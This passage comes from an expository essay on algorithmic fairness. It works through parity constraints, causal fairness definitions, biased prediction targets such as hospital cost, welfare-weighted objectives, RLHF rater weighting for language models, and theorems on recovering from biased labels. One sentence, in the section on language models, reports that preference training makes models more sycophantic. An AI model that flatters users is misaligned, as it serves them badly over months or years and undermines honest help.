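People who take this view usually reject parity constraints as well, because a constraint equalizes a statistic across groups without accounting for how the decisions affect people. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that we should expect accurate predictions to produce different error rates when risk is distributed differently across groups.

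Suppose a lender has perfectly accurate scores and 100 applicants in each of two groups. In both groups, half of the applicants have an 80% chance of repaying. The other half have a 20% chance in group A and a 40% chance in group B. The lender approves everyone above 50%, so in each group it approves only the applicants with an 80% chance. It therefore approves 40 of the 50 people in A who would repay, or 80%, but only 40 of the 60 in B, or 67%. Group B seems to fare worse because its weaker applicants are more likely to repay than A's. To bring B up to 80% without refusing anyone it now approves, the lender would have to lend to 20 more people in B, each with a 40% chance of repaying, and 12 people from the group the constraint was supposed to protect would default.

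A lender may have a clear idea of what a good decision is, but in college admissions people disagree about how much academic preparation to give up for diversity. In the 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues argue that fairness constraints, which might seem a neutral way to settle the disagreement, often make the class both less academically prepared and less diverse than it could have been. They call a policy strongly Pareto dominated if there is another feasible policy that everyone in the debate would prefer, however they weigh the two goals.

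Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated a million applicants to a college with room for a quarter of them. One racial group had fewer educational opportunities and therefore lower average test scores. Everyone on the admissions committee wanted a higher predicted number of graduates and more students from that group. For each of five causal definitions of fairness, the researchers worked out every policy that satisfied it. These definitions refer to what would have happened if the college had decided differently or if an applicant had been of another race. Every policy that satisfied any of the five was dominated, meaning that everyone on the committee would have preferred some other policy. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives the general result, under mild assumptions about how applicants' characteristics are distributed.

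The college with four places shows how this can happen. One of the five definitions, counterfactual predictive parity, requires that among rejected applicants the same share of each group would have graduated if admitted. If the college rejects somebody from each group and holds no lotteries, only two possible selections comply. The better one admits the A applicants with 90%, 80% and 70% chances of graduating and the B applicant with a 50% chance. The rejected applicants in each group then have an average chance of 60%, but only because the college turned away the two best applicants from B. It admits one student from B and can expect 2.90 graduates, compared with two students from B and 3.10 expected graduates under the weight of 1.25.

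Path-specific fairness, in the version that Corbett-Davies and colleagues study, is stricter still. It requires that an applicant's chance of admission would be the same if their race had been different and had changed their schooling, and so their test score. The applicant with the best chance of admission must therefore have the same chance, on average, as all the people they might have been in the other group. That is possible only if each of those people also has the best chance. If any score could have turned into any other, those people make up the whole of the other group, and the same rule then requires everyone in the applicant's own group to have that chance too. Since all applicants must have the same chance, the college has to hold a lottery. It could avoid one if a change of race would shift every score by the same number of points, because it could then set the groups' thresholds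 that far apart, but real effects of schooling are unlikely to be so uniform.

The dominance argument is weaker against simpler constraints such as demographic parity, which is not among the five definitions in the simulation. With four places and groups of equal size, demographic parity gives each group two places, and the best way to fill them is the selection that the weight of 1.25 produced. No other selection beats it on both counts. The economists can still object that the rule hides a value judgement. A college that adopts it behaves as though a graduate from B were worth between 1.08 and 1.6 graduates from A, and it might have chosen a different number if it had set the weight explicitly.

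Not every causal measure fails. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) proposes comparing each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with what the rate would be if the college did not exist. Many undominated policies can score perfectly on that measure.

A defender of the original definitions could also reject the premise that policies should be judged by the number of graduates and minority students. Someone who thinks applicants are entitled to a certain kind of treatment may accept fewer of both. But many people support fairness constraints because they expect disadvantaged groups to benefit, and for them the result is a serious problem.

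### Why the theorem permits a new target

All of these results rest on the assumption that people agree on the outcome of interest. Rambachan and colleagues call this assumption important and leave disagreement about the outcome to future research. They cite the hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of health as a case where it fails.

Mullainathan co-wrote both the hospital study, which recommends changing what the model predicts, and the papers arguing that a wish for fairness should not change the model. These positions are compatible because the theorem compares planners who have the same outcome of interest, data and beliefs, and who differ only in their weights. It shows that they should all make the same predictions, but it doesn't compare one set of records with another.

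A hospital manager who gives Black and White patients equal weight and wants to enrol the sickest people should also stop predicting cost, because the cost model gives places to healthier patients ahead of sicker ones. She would change the target to make the model more accurate about $Y^*$, and Black patients would gain as a result. The theorem instead rules out making a model less accurate about $Y^*$ for the sake of fairness, for example by adding a penalty in training or removing race from its inputs.

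In their shorter paper, Rambachan and colleagues split the difference between two groups' average predictions into three parts:

$$\text{gap in predictions} = \text{gap in } Y^* + \text{gap in measurement error} + \text{gap in estimation error}.$$

Better training data can shrink the estimation error, and a better proxy can shrink the measurement error. Changing the model cannot remove a real gap in $Y^*$, and addressing that gap needs policies that act earlier in people's lives. At the college with 80 places, the two groups have equal potential, so the whole gap of 20 percentage points in recorded success is measurement error.

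The shorter paper offers two interpretations of the hospital case. Perhaps everyone wanted to predict health, which no single number captures, and the developers used cost for convenience. The hospital then has a measurement problem, and the theorem applies once the hospital has corrected for the error. Or perhaps hospitals and insurers cared about cost, while society cares about health. In that case there is no single planner, and somebody has to regulate the hospital.

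The longer paper does study regulation, in a market where some firms are prejudiced. It concludes that a regulator who can inspect the data, the training procedure and the decision rule should let firms use any characteristic that predicts the outcome but ban group membership from their decision rules. Such audits eliminate discrimination in the paper's model of the market. But the analysis assumes that firms and regulator agree on the outcome, that group membership predicts nothing once the other characteristics are known, and that the regulator wants only to stop discrimination. Such an audit would catch a hospital that set a stricter cut-off for Black patients, but would probably pass one that predicted cost accurately and applied the same cut-off to everyone.

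### Correcting a target by belief

If the planner can translate a biased measure into beliefs about what matters, she might not need a new target at all. Suppose again that a hospital spends $2,000 per chronic condition on White patients and $1,500 on Black patients. If it knows this, it can divide each patient's predicted spending by the right figure and recover the number of conditions. To enrol everyone with at least four, it would set the cut-off at $8,000 for White patients and $6,000 for Black patients. More generally, if records show $c_g$ units of the measured outcome for each unit of the outcome of interest, the rule becomes

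$$\text{admit if} \quad \tilde\theta(g,w) > \frac{c_g\,\tau}{\psi_g},$$

where $\tilde\theta(g,w)$ is the predicted measured outcome. The threshold for a group can therefore be lower because the records understate its needs (a low $c_g$) or because the planner values its outcomes more (a high $\psi_g$). A hospital that believed its spending records were fair, but put a weight of 4/3 on Black patients, would arrive at the same $8,000 and $6,000. Anyone who sees only the two cut-offs can't tell a correction from a preference, which matters if people accept one and object to the other.

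The correction is only as good as the belief behind it, and a team cannot test that belief with the training data because, as Rambachan and colleagues note, the likelihood of the data depends only on the measured outcome. If one administrator thinks the college's grade records are accurate and another thinks they miss 20 able people in every 100 from group B, ten more years of the same records will not settle their disagreement. They need other evidence, such as the laboratory results that the hospital researchers compared with spending. If a team has a better measure for everyone, it may as well train on that measure. Beliefs are most useful when the team has the better measure for only a few hundred people and can use the data on those people to estimate the correction for everyone else.

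Even then, a single correction per group may be too crude. In the real hospital, the racial gap in spending was smaller among patients with the same specific conditions than among patients with the same number of conditions, so the right correction depends on which conditions a patient has. Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution to label bias in arrest records. They report that practitioners often change the target to arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe the police record more evenly.

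A correct belief about applicants' potential may not change whom a college admits. Say the college with 80 places is sure that 20 of the 70 applicants from B without a recorded success have as much potential as anyone. Those 70 look alike in the data, so the best estimate of each one's chance of success is 20 in 70, or 29%. The model already fills all 80 places with near-certain successes, so the belief changes no decisions unless the college also weights success in B more than 3.5 times as heavily as success in A. If it does, it will start replacing near-certain successes from A with applicants drawn at random from the 70, and about five in seven of those will lack that potential.

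## The case for writing social values into the objective

Rambachan and colleagues' planner trains the most accurate model she can and applies her values afterwards, when she sets the thresholds. Other researchers would put the values into the quantity that the system maximises, so that a college or an employer states whose welfare counts, and how much. An objective that includes only prediction errors or profit also favours some people over others, but without anyone having to defend the choice.

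### Three formulas

The most modest version is the penalised loss, $L(f) + \lambda\,\text{gap}(f)$, where $L(f)$ is the ordinary loss, $\text{gap}(f)$ measures the disparity between groups, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to that disparity. At the college with four places, admitting three students from group A and one from B gave 3.15 expected graduates, and admitting two from each gave 3.10. If the college deducts 0.03 graduates for each place by which the groups differ, the first class scores 3.09 and the second still scores 3.10, so the college now prefers the second.

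A worst-group objective replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group the model serves worst. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes it as

$$\min_f \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(f),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$ and the weights $q_g$ are never negative and add up to one. The weighted average is largest when all the weight falls on the worst group. In practice, training moves in small steps, and *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) explains that a group with a higher current loss gets more weight in the next step.

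Suppose there are 900 people in group A and 100 in group B. One model makes errors on 5% of A and 30% of B, and another on 10% of A and 12% of B. The first has the lower average error, 7.5% against 10.2%, but the second is better under the worst-group objective because its higher group error rate is 12% rather than 30%. Neither this objective nor a penalty on error rates would help the college with 80 places, whose model makes no recorded errors in either group.

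The most ambitious version is a social welfare function. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, describes a general form:

$$\max_d \; E\big[v(Y)\big].$$

Here $d$ is the decision rule, $Y$ is how well each affected person ends up, for example in income, and $v$ rises more and more slowly as $Y$ grows. If $v$ is the square root, an extra \$2,100 for someone with an income of \$10,000 raises $v$ by as much as an extra \$4,100 for someone with an income of \$40,000.

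Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use a family of such functions that also gives each person $i$ a weight $w_i$:

$$J = \frac{1}{\rho}\sum_i w_i\,(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho}.$$

$U_i$ measures how well the system serves person $i$, $\varepsilon$ is a positive constant, and $\rho$ is at most 1. If $\rho$ is zero, $J$ is instead the weighted sum of the logarithms of $U_i+\varepsilon$. With $\rho = 1$ and equal weights, maximising $J$ means maximising the average $U_i$. Lower values of $\rho$ give more priority to people whom the system serves badly. Ding and colleagues prove that if exactly one allocation is best for the worst-off person, a sufficiently negative $\rho$ selects it whatever the weights are. Caring only about the worst-off person is therefore an extreme case of diminishing returns.

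### Why a penalty is often a constraint

A developer who prefers a constraint would minimise $L(f)$ subject to $\text{gap}(f) \le r$. The standard way to solve such a problem is to form the Lagrangian,

$$L(f) + \lambda\big(\text{gap}(f) - r\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

For a given $\lambda$, the term $\lambda r$ is a fixed number, so minimising the Lagrangian is the same as minimising the penalised loss. Let $f^*$ be the model that does so, and set $r$ equal to its gap. Any other model $f$ that meets the constraint then satisfies

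$$L(f) \;\ge\; L(f^*) + \lambda\big(\text{gap}(f^*) - \text{gap}(f)\big) \;\ge\; L(f^*).$$

So $f^*$ also solves the constrained problem, and every penalty amounts to a constraint at some level. In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) derive the corresponding hiring rule for an employer who maximises profit under a fairness constraint. The employer hires an applicant with features $x$ if $l(x) > \lambda p(x)$, where $l(x)$ is the expected profit from the hire and $p(x)$ is its effect on the gap. The constraint works like a tax on hires that widen the gap and a subsidy for hires that narrow it.

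The reverse does not always hold. Hutter (2019), in *Fairness without Regret*, uses the example of six made-up applicants to a university that values IQ and grades. The last two columns give weighted scores, with IQ divided by 10.

| Applicant | IQ | Grade | Equal weights | 35% on IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bob | 150 | 7 | 11 | 9.8 |
| Eve | 150 | 5 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Isa | 110 | 9 | 10 | 9.7 |
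| Max | 70 | 9 | 8 | 8.3 |
| Zac | 140 | 8 | 11 | 10.1 |

If the university has one place and wants the best grade among applicants with an IQ of at least 105, it admits Isa. No weighted score of grade and IQ ranks her first, because Amy scores higher when IQ has less than half the weight and Zac scores higher when it has more than a quarter. A lottery removes this discrepancy between the IQ minimum and the weighted score. If Amy has a 75% chance of the place and Zac has a 25% chance, the average IQ equals Isa's and the average grade is better than hers. Agarwal and colleagues' training method returns a random mixture of models, which serves the same purpose.

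The choice also matters when circumstances change, because a penalty limits how many expected graduates the college will give up to narrow the gap, whereas a constraint fixes the gap however many that takes. Suppose next year the second-best applicant from B has a 30% chance of graduating instead of 65%. A college required to admit two from each group would give up 0.40 expected graduates. A college with a penalty of 0.03 per place would go back to admitting three from A and one from B.

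### Using the vagueness of the objective

Few universities could say why IQ and grades should count equally. Hutter proposes to take advantage of this. The university agrees on a range of reasonable weights, finds the best class for each weight in the range, and picks the fairest of those classes. In symbols,

$$s_\theta = \arg\max_s U_\theta(s), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta \in \Theta} F(s_\theta),$$

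where $s$ is a possible class, $\theta$ is the weight on IQ, $\Theta$ is the reasonable range and $F$ measures fairness.

With two places and equal weights, the university admits Bob and Zac, both men. Requiring it to admit at least one woman would lower the total score from 22 to 21. But if any weight on IQ between one third and two thirds is reasonable, the university can choose 35%, which ranks Zac and Amy highest. Hutter says this choice involves no regret, because nobody had a better reason for 50% than for 35%. Two women would rank highest only if IQ counted for less than a quarter, which is outside the agreed range.

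The argument fails for anyone who has a reason for equal weights. It also assumes unbiased data, and Hutter warns that too wide a range makes rigging possible. A university that chose the range after seeing the applicants could easily pick one that produced the class it wanted. Still, a committee may find it easier to agree on a range than on a single number, and Hutter suggests pooling the weights that different experts propose. Choosing among several recorded outcomes is a similar idea, but it needs separate evidence about its drawbacks.

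### When profit defines fairness

Somebody has to decide what belongs in the range at all. Kasy and Abebe argue that most work on fairness skips this step by taking the decision-maker's goal as given. They call whatever the decision-maker wants from people "merit", such as productivity in the case of an employer. Their main example of a fairness definition is predictive parity, which requires that the people selected from each group have the same average merit:

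$$E[M \mid \hat{Y}=1,\, G=A] = E[M \mid \hat{Y}=1,\, G=B].$$

An employer might predict perfectly who would be profitable and hire exactly those people. Everyone hired from either group is then profitable, so the equation holds. True positive rates are also equal, because the employer hires everyone who would be profitable. The employer counts as fair by both criteria, no matter how few people it hires from B or why the others in B would be unprofitable. This criticism doesn't apply to demographic parity because demographic parity doesn't refer to merit.

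Better prediction can make decisions fairer by the standard of predictive parity while leaving people worse off. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in group A and 60 of 100 in group B would be productive, and a productive worker brings in twice their wage. An employer who knows only each applicant's group profits most by hiring all 200, but this violates predictive parity because 80% of its workers from A are productive and only 60% of those from B. If the employer then acquires a perfect test, it hires only the 80 productive applicants from A and the 60 from B, which satisfies predictive parity but leaves 60 people without jobs, 40 of them from B. In another of Kasy and Abebe's examples, a law requires predictive parity, and the employer complies by rejecting the less productive half of one group, even though hiring them had been profitable.

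The two researchers looked for the same pattern in data on COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. They estimated how the score affects time in jail and simulated two alternatives to the real scores. One lowered Black defendants' scores by a point and raised white defendants' by a point. The other gave the top score to everyone who reoffended within two years and the bottom score to everyone else.

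| Scores | Black high scorers who reoffended | White high scorers who reoffended | Average jail days, Black | Average jail days, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% | 55% | 49 | 37 |
| Actual | 64% | 60% | 53 | 29 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% | 100% | 66 | 43 |

Perfect prediction is entirely fair by predictive parity, and the adjusted scores are the least fair. But the racial gap in jail time is about 12 days with the adjusted scores and about 23 with either the actual scores or perfect prediction. The estimates assume that the recorded features account for everything that influenced both scores and jail time, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption. The longer sentences under perfect prediction probably also reflect the decision to give every future reoffender the maximum score, since the share of defendants with high scores barely changed. The comparison between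 the adjusted and actual scores is more informative.

Kasy and Abebe then ask who chooses the objective. They suggest working backwards from a system's decisions to the welfare weights that would justify them, to see whose interests the system already serves. If treating someone with features $x$ costs $c$ and improves their outcome by $\Delta(x)$ on average, treatment is worthwhile only when their weight $\omega(x)$ exceeds $c/\Delta(x)$. Suppose a training programme costs \$1,000 per person and raises one group's income by \$500 and another's by \$2,000. An agency that admits the first group and rejects the second acts as though it valued an extra dollar of income at more than \$2 for the first group and less than 50 cents for the second.

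### From the employer to the public

In a 2024 review, Kasy illustrates the argument with a firm that promotes whoever an algorithm predicts will be most profitable. The firm passes over two Black employees because the algorithm predicts they will have children or relatives to care for. An economist concludes that there is no discrimination, since the firm is maximising profit as intended. Kasy would instead ask how the promotions affect the employees' incomes and careers, and give more weight to those who are worse off. Kasy also allows the objective to be a weighted average of the employees' welfare and the firm's profit.

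The review extends the earlier result from perfect prediction to nearly perfect prediction. Let a productive worker be worth 1 and an unproductive one 0, let $w$ be the wage, and let $R$ be the profit per applicant that the employer loses through mistakes. The gap in true positive rates is then at most

$$\frac{R}{\min(w,\,1-w)}\left(\frac{1}{P_A}+\frac{1}{P_B}\right),$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the shares of all applicants who are productive members of A and of B. As $R$ approaches zero, so does the gap. Kasy infers that if firms maximise profit and predict well, biased algorithms may not be a central cause of racial inequality.

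This inference is weak for small groups, because $P_B$ is in the denominator. Suppose the wage is 0.5, half of each group is productive, and B makes up a tenth of applicants. An employer who rejects 40% of the productive applicants in B and makes no other mistakes loses only 4% of the maximum profit, despite a gap of 40 percentage points between the groups in the share of productive applicants hired. Ordinary fairness constraints would catch this employer, so they add to what its own interests already require.

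*The Means of Prediction* (Kasy, 2025) argues that, in AI generally, whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy chooses what a system maximises. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) adds that AI systems usually cause controversy because people disagree about the objective, and less often because the system failed to achieve it. Kasy proposes letting the people affected choose the objective, for example through randomly selected panels like juries, or through votes that people can delegate to someone they trust.

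### Language models and whose preferences count

Researchers have recently tried group weights and worst-group objectives on language models. Developers commonly train these models by showing people two answers to the same question, asking which is better, and making the preferred answers more likely. Pooling the results gives more influence to groups with more raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling an unrepresentative set of raters already combines their preferences by an unstated rule. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that this rule generally does not maximise total welfare. After ordinary training, giving some raters more weight would still raise welfare, while giving others more would lower it.

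Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, chose weights with the lottery that citizens' assemblies use. They took 57,750 comparisons by 1,394 real raters and calculated each rater's chance $\pi_i$ of being drawn for a panel that matches American adults in age, religion and five other characteristics. They then minimised

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i \pi_i}\sum_i \pi_i\, L_i(f),$$

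where $L_i$ is the average loss on rater $i$'s comparisons. Another AI model judged the results against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had drawn up. The weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. A model trained on a single panel of 145 raters beat it 61.8% of the time.

The weights therefore made only a small difference. Sana and colleagues prove that, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, training on a panel has the same objective as weighting. Better representation alone doesn't explain the panel's larger advantage. Training on the panel also changed the model more, but the ranking stayed the same when they shortened that training to compensate. They used only one panel, so its larger advantage could still be due to luck in the draw.

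A worst-group objective can do badly for the group it is meant to protect. The usual version for language models estimates a separate reward function $r_u$ for each group $u$, which scores answers by that group's taste, and then solves

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; E\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ is a question and $y$ is the model's answer. The last term keeps the model close to its starting point. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested this objective on small models with simulated majority and minority groups. On a film-review task, the minority's score was 0.673 when it supplied 20% of the data but 0.590 when it supplied 1%. A model given the groups' true tastes scored 0.808. So few comparisons give a poor estimate of what the minority wants, and the model is then trained to satisfy that estimate.

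Mukherjee and colleagues call the method "suboptimal for both subgroups" when the data are this unbalanced, although most of their reported results concern the minority. Their alternative uses everyone's data to learn what the groups have in common. With a 1% minority, it raised the minority's score to 0.687, and on a mathematics task with a 5% minority, from 0.137 to 0.288. When the minority supplied 15% or 20% of the mathematics data, the original method did better.

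Worst-group training also has a flaw that more data would not fix. If two models are both wrong about 20% of group B, but one is wrong about 5% of group A and the other about 18%, the objective rates them equally. A welfare function with diminishing returns would rank the first higher. The loss of average accuracy may be modest, and *FinRegQA-EU* describes it as small next to the gain for the worst group. According to *MPO* (2025), worst-group training of language models is also unstable and resource-intensive, because it requires several reward models.

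Ding and colleagues used their welfare function to choose which 20% of comparisons people would label, and an AI system labeled the rest. The people were profiles with artificial preferences. With $\rho = 1$, doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the profiles improved the accuracy of that group's labels by 9 to 10 percentage points but made the others' labels worse. Lowering $\rho$ to −5 recovered part of that loss. But changing the weights and $\rho$ hardly affected the trained models. In the two collections of profiles where the team compared four settings, each measure of how well the models predicted preferences varied by at most 0.13 points. Choosing comparisons by their method instead of at random improved the predictions by at least 0.37 points.

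Some developers avoid choosing weights by training a separate reward model for each kind of taste. In a simulation with 60 artificial raters, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, raised accuracy this way from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. This can work for a chatbot, which can give different people different answers, but a college with four places can't admit every applicant and still has to choose weights.

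All these experiments assume that what people prefer is good for them. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real people preferred models trained on such ratings, but warns that the training also makes models more sycophantic, which may serve users badly over months or years. Like other measured outcomes, ratings have faults, and a welfare function built on them will have the same faults.

### Who sets the weights, and who would use them

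Critics can object that any set of weights is arbitrary. Kasy and Abebe's calculation of implied weights partly answers this, since a system without stated weights still favours some people. Ding and colleagues give a more practical answer by proving that if some allocation can meet a minimum standard for every group, a welfare-maximising allocation also meets those standards under some set of group weights. People could therefore argue about minimum standards, which are easier to understand, and leave the weights to the developers.

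They would still need a fair way to have that argument. Autor (2026), an economist who reviewed Kasy's book favourably, expects people to deride appeals to representative democracy at present. Randomly selected panels avoid some of the problems of elections, but Sana and colleagues acknowledge that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

Kasy accepts the objection that firms will not adopt society's objective on their own. In a passage that Autor quotes, Kasy writes in the book that people who want change need "strategic leverage over the profits" of those who control AI. He looks to workers, consumers, the media and the law for that leverage.

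A government could supply some of it by making the penalty part of the firm's own profit. Kasy and Abebe imagine a subsidy for hiring from a disadvantaged group. With the subsidy, the employer hires everyone in that group and the productive applicants from the other. When the government withdraws it, the employer hires only productive applicants and satisfies predictive parity, but the variance of outcomes, which are on a scale from 0 to 2 in the example, rises from 3/16 to 1/2.

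## When a constraint can repair a biased target and when it cannot

In the example of the college with 80 places, 50 of the 100 applicants in each group have potential, but the grade records show only 30 successes in group B. The college therefore admits 50 people from A and 30 from B. Its model makes no errors on those records, so requiring equal true positive rates or equalized odds would not change any decisions.

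Demographic parity would require the college to admit 40 applicants from each group, so it would have to turn away ten people from A, all of whom have potential, and find ten more in B. The 70 remaining applicants in B look alike in the data, and 20 of them have potential, so ten chosen at random would include about three who do. With a target that captured potential, the college could identify all 100 able applicants and admit four in five of those in each group.

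| Target and constraint | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | Admitted with potential | Able applicants in A who get in | Able applicants in B who get in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded success, no constraint | 50 | 30 | 80 | 100% | 60% |
| Recorded success, demographic parity | 40 | 40 | about 73 | 80% | 66% |
| Potential | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80% | 80% |

The biased records harm the 20 overlooked applicants but not the college, since all 80 of its students have potential either way. Among applicants with potential, demographic parity narrows the gap in admission rates between the two groups from 40 percentage points to 14, but about seven places go to people without potential. To close the gap with these records, the college would have to admit about 34 people from A and 46 from B, and 11 of them would lack potential.

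To get to the last row, the college would need both a new label and new information about its applicants, such as scores from a test that everyone sits. The hospital did not need more information, because the features it already had could predict health.

### Cut-offs decide how many, and the target decides who

Now suppose the bias is the simpler kind discussed earlier, where the records understate everyone in B by ten points. Setting B's cut-off ten points lower then admits exactly the people a single cut-off would have admitted if the marks were accurate. If the college is right that the groups are equally good, it can get the same result without knowing the size of the error by taking the top 40 from each.

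The repair fails if the error varies within B. Suppose the records understate scores by 15 points for B's applicants from overcrowded schools and by 5 points for the rest of B. An applicant who deserves a 75 is then recorded at 60, and one who deserves a 68 is recorded at 63. Any cut-off for B that admits the better applicant also admits the worse one, and a cut-off of 62 admits only the worse one.

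Group cut-offs can undo a bias that keeps the true order of people within each group, but not one that reorders people or makes people with different chances of success look the same. This is because a cut-off only determines how far down the list the college admits. Let $q(x)$ be the true chance of success of someone with features $x$, and let $\tilde q(x)$ be the chance that the records show a success. Cut-offs can reproduce the right selection if, within each group, $\tilde q(x)$ always rises when $q(x)$ does.

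Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that several standard models of biased data have this property. In one of them, people from B who succeed stay in the records with probability $\beta_+$ and people who fail with probability $\beta_-$. The records then mislabel a share $\nu$ of the remaining successes as failures, which gives

$$\tilde q(x) = \frac{(1-\nu)\,q(x)}{(1-c)\,q(x)+c}, \qquad c = \beta_-/\beta_+.$$

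This always increases with $q(x)$. If nobody is missing from the records, $c$ is 1 and the formula simplifies to $(1-\nu)\,q(x)$. Everyone in B is then marked down by the same proportion, much as Kleinberg and Raghavan's committee divides every minority applicant's potential by the same factor.

The college can sometimes make the method work by using smaller groups. If the 15-point error affects everyone from overcrowded schools equally, a separate cut-off for those schools restores the right order. But the college has to know which schools are overcrowded, and each group must contain enough applicants.

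### The same 20 successes, lost at random

How the records lost the 20 successes matters more than the number. Suppose the applications do show who has potential, but a clerk failed to record 20 of the 50 successes in B, chosen at random. The model learns that able applicants succeed 100% of the time in A and 60% in B. It fills the places with all 50 able applicants from A and a random 30 of the 50 from B, so the true positive rates on the records are 100% and 60%. To equalise them, the college admits four in five able applicants from each group, which gives 40 from A and 40 from B, all with potential.

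The constraint completely repairs this bias, though it did nothing when poor schooling hid the same number of people. But the records would look the same if they were accurate and those 50 people in B really had only a 60% chance of success. Moving ten places from A to B would then reduce the expected number of successes from 68 to 64. As before, only evidence from outside the records can show whether they are biased.

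### Blum and Stangl's theorem

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved general conditions under which a constraint can repair a biased target. They argue for fairness constraints on grounds of accuracy alone. If the training data are biased, a constraint that seems to make a model less accurate may bring its predictions closer to the truth.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 look promising. In truth, 40 of the promising applicants and 10 of the others in each group would succeed. The records miss half of B's successes at random, so they show 20 successes and 30 failures among B's promising applicants. A model trained to minimize recorded errors therefore rejects all of B. If the model must have equal true positive rates in both groups, it can reject all of B only by also rejecting all of A, which would add many recorded errors. It now makes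 the fewest recorded errors by admitting the promising applicants from both groups. Recorded errors rise from 45 to 55, while true errors fall from 70 to 40.

The general result assumes that the best possible classifier selects the same share of each group and is wrong about a share $e$ of people in each, with those errors spread evenly. Group B makes up a share $r$ of the population. The classifier with the fewest recorded errors, among those with equal true positive rates on the biased records, is then the best classifier for the truth if

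$$(1-r)(1-2e) + r\big[(1-e)\beta_+(1-2\nu) - e\beta_-\big] > 0$$

and

$$(1-r)(1-2e) + r\big[(1-e)\beta_- - e\beta_+(1-2\nu)\big] > 0.$$

When mislabelling is the only fault, the second condition always holds and the first simplifies to $2r\nu(1-e) < 1-2e$. Without the constraint, the model rejects everyone in group B unless $2\nu(1-e) < 1-2e$. The constraint therefore lets the model tolerate $1/r$ times as much mislabelling. If $e$ is 20% and B is a quarter of the population, an unconstrained model rejects everyone in B once more than 37.5% of the group's successes are mislabelled. The constrained model still selects the right people however many successes are mislabelled, as long as a few are labelled correctly.

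The proof has four steps.

1. The best classifier satisfies the constraint on the biased records. The faults remove successes in B without regard to features, so the share of remaining successes that the classifier selects doesn't change.
2. Any other classifier must reject some people whom the best one accepts, or accept some whom it rejects. If it does both within a group, it can correct some of each while keeping the true positive rate fixed, and its recorded errors fall. Only classifiers that deviate in one direction per group can therefore compete.
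3. The constraint forces those deviations to have the same direction and size in both groups.
4. Recorded errors now change in a straight line as the deviation grows, so the minimum lies at one end: the best classifier, rejecting everybody or accepting everybody. The two inequalities say that the best classifier beats the other two.

Equalized odds fails on the same example, even though it is the stricter rule. Selecting the promising applicants in B means selecting 30 of its 75 recorded failures, a false positive rate of 40%, compared with 20% in A. Most of that difference comes from able people whom the records mislabelled as failures. They count as false positives, and because equalized odds requires equal false positive rates, it forbids the right selection.

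Demographic parity gives the right answer in this example, but fails when successful people are missing from the data altogether. If half of each group would truly succeed but half of B's successes are missing, only a third of the people recorded in B are successes. Equalising selection rates on those records forces the model to select too many people from B or too few from A. Blum and Stangl call demographic parity inadequate for mislabelling too, but that seems too harsh, since random mislabelling doesn't change how many people a classifier selects. Sharma and Deshpande give conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best classifier.

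Sharma and Deshpande also show that the two inequalities are necessary, so requiring equal true positive rates cannot recover the best classifier when either fails. They relax the assumption about errors by letting the chance of error vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a common limit under one half. The more restrictive assumptions remain, namely that the groups truly succeed at the same rate and that the bias does not depend on features.

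*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) claims the opposite, that systematic mislabelling puts errors into training data that constraints on predictions cannot address. The theorem is a counterexample, so this claim is wrong in general. It is right about the college whose records hid 20 people because of their schooling, where the bias depended on features. Developers who are unsure can add bias to clean data and test whether a constraint removes it, using software described in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022).

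### Reweighting and corrected labels

Another way to use the same kind of assumption is to repair the training data. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, suppose that the true labels satisfy some fairness criterion, and that whoever produced the records was biased but otherwise tried to be accurate. More exactly, the recorded labels are as close as possible to the true ones, given the amount of bias. When the criterion is demographic parity, it follows that

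$$\frac{\tilde q(x)}{1-\tilde q(x)} = k_g\,\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)},$$

with one constant $k_g$ for each group. If $k_B$ is a quarter, someone in B with a true 80% chance of success (odds of 4 to 1) appears to have a 50% chance, and someone with a true 50% chance appears to have 20%.

To undo this, the developer gives each recorded success in B four times the weight of a recorded failure. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels, apart from a change in how often each kind of person appears. Nobody knows $k_g$ in advance, so they train a model, measure the gap in selection rates, adjust the weights and train again. The bias they assume keeps the order within each group. Weights also cannot help a kind of applicant with no recorded successes, such as the college's 20 hidden applicants, because there is no success to weight.

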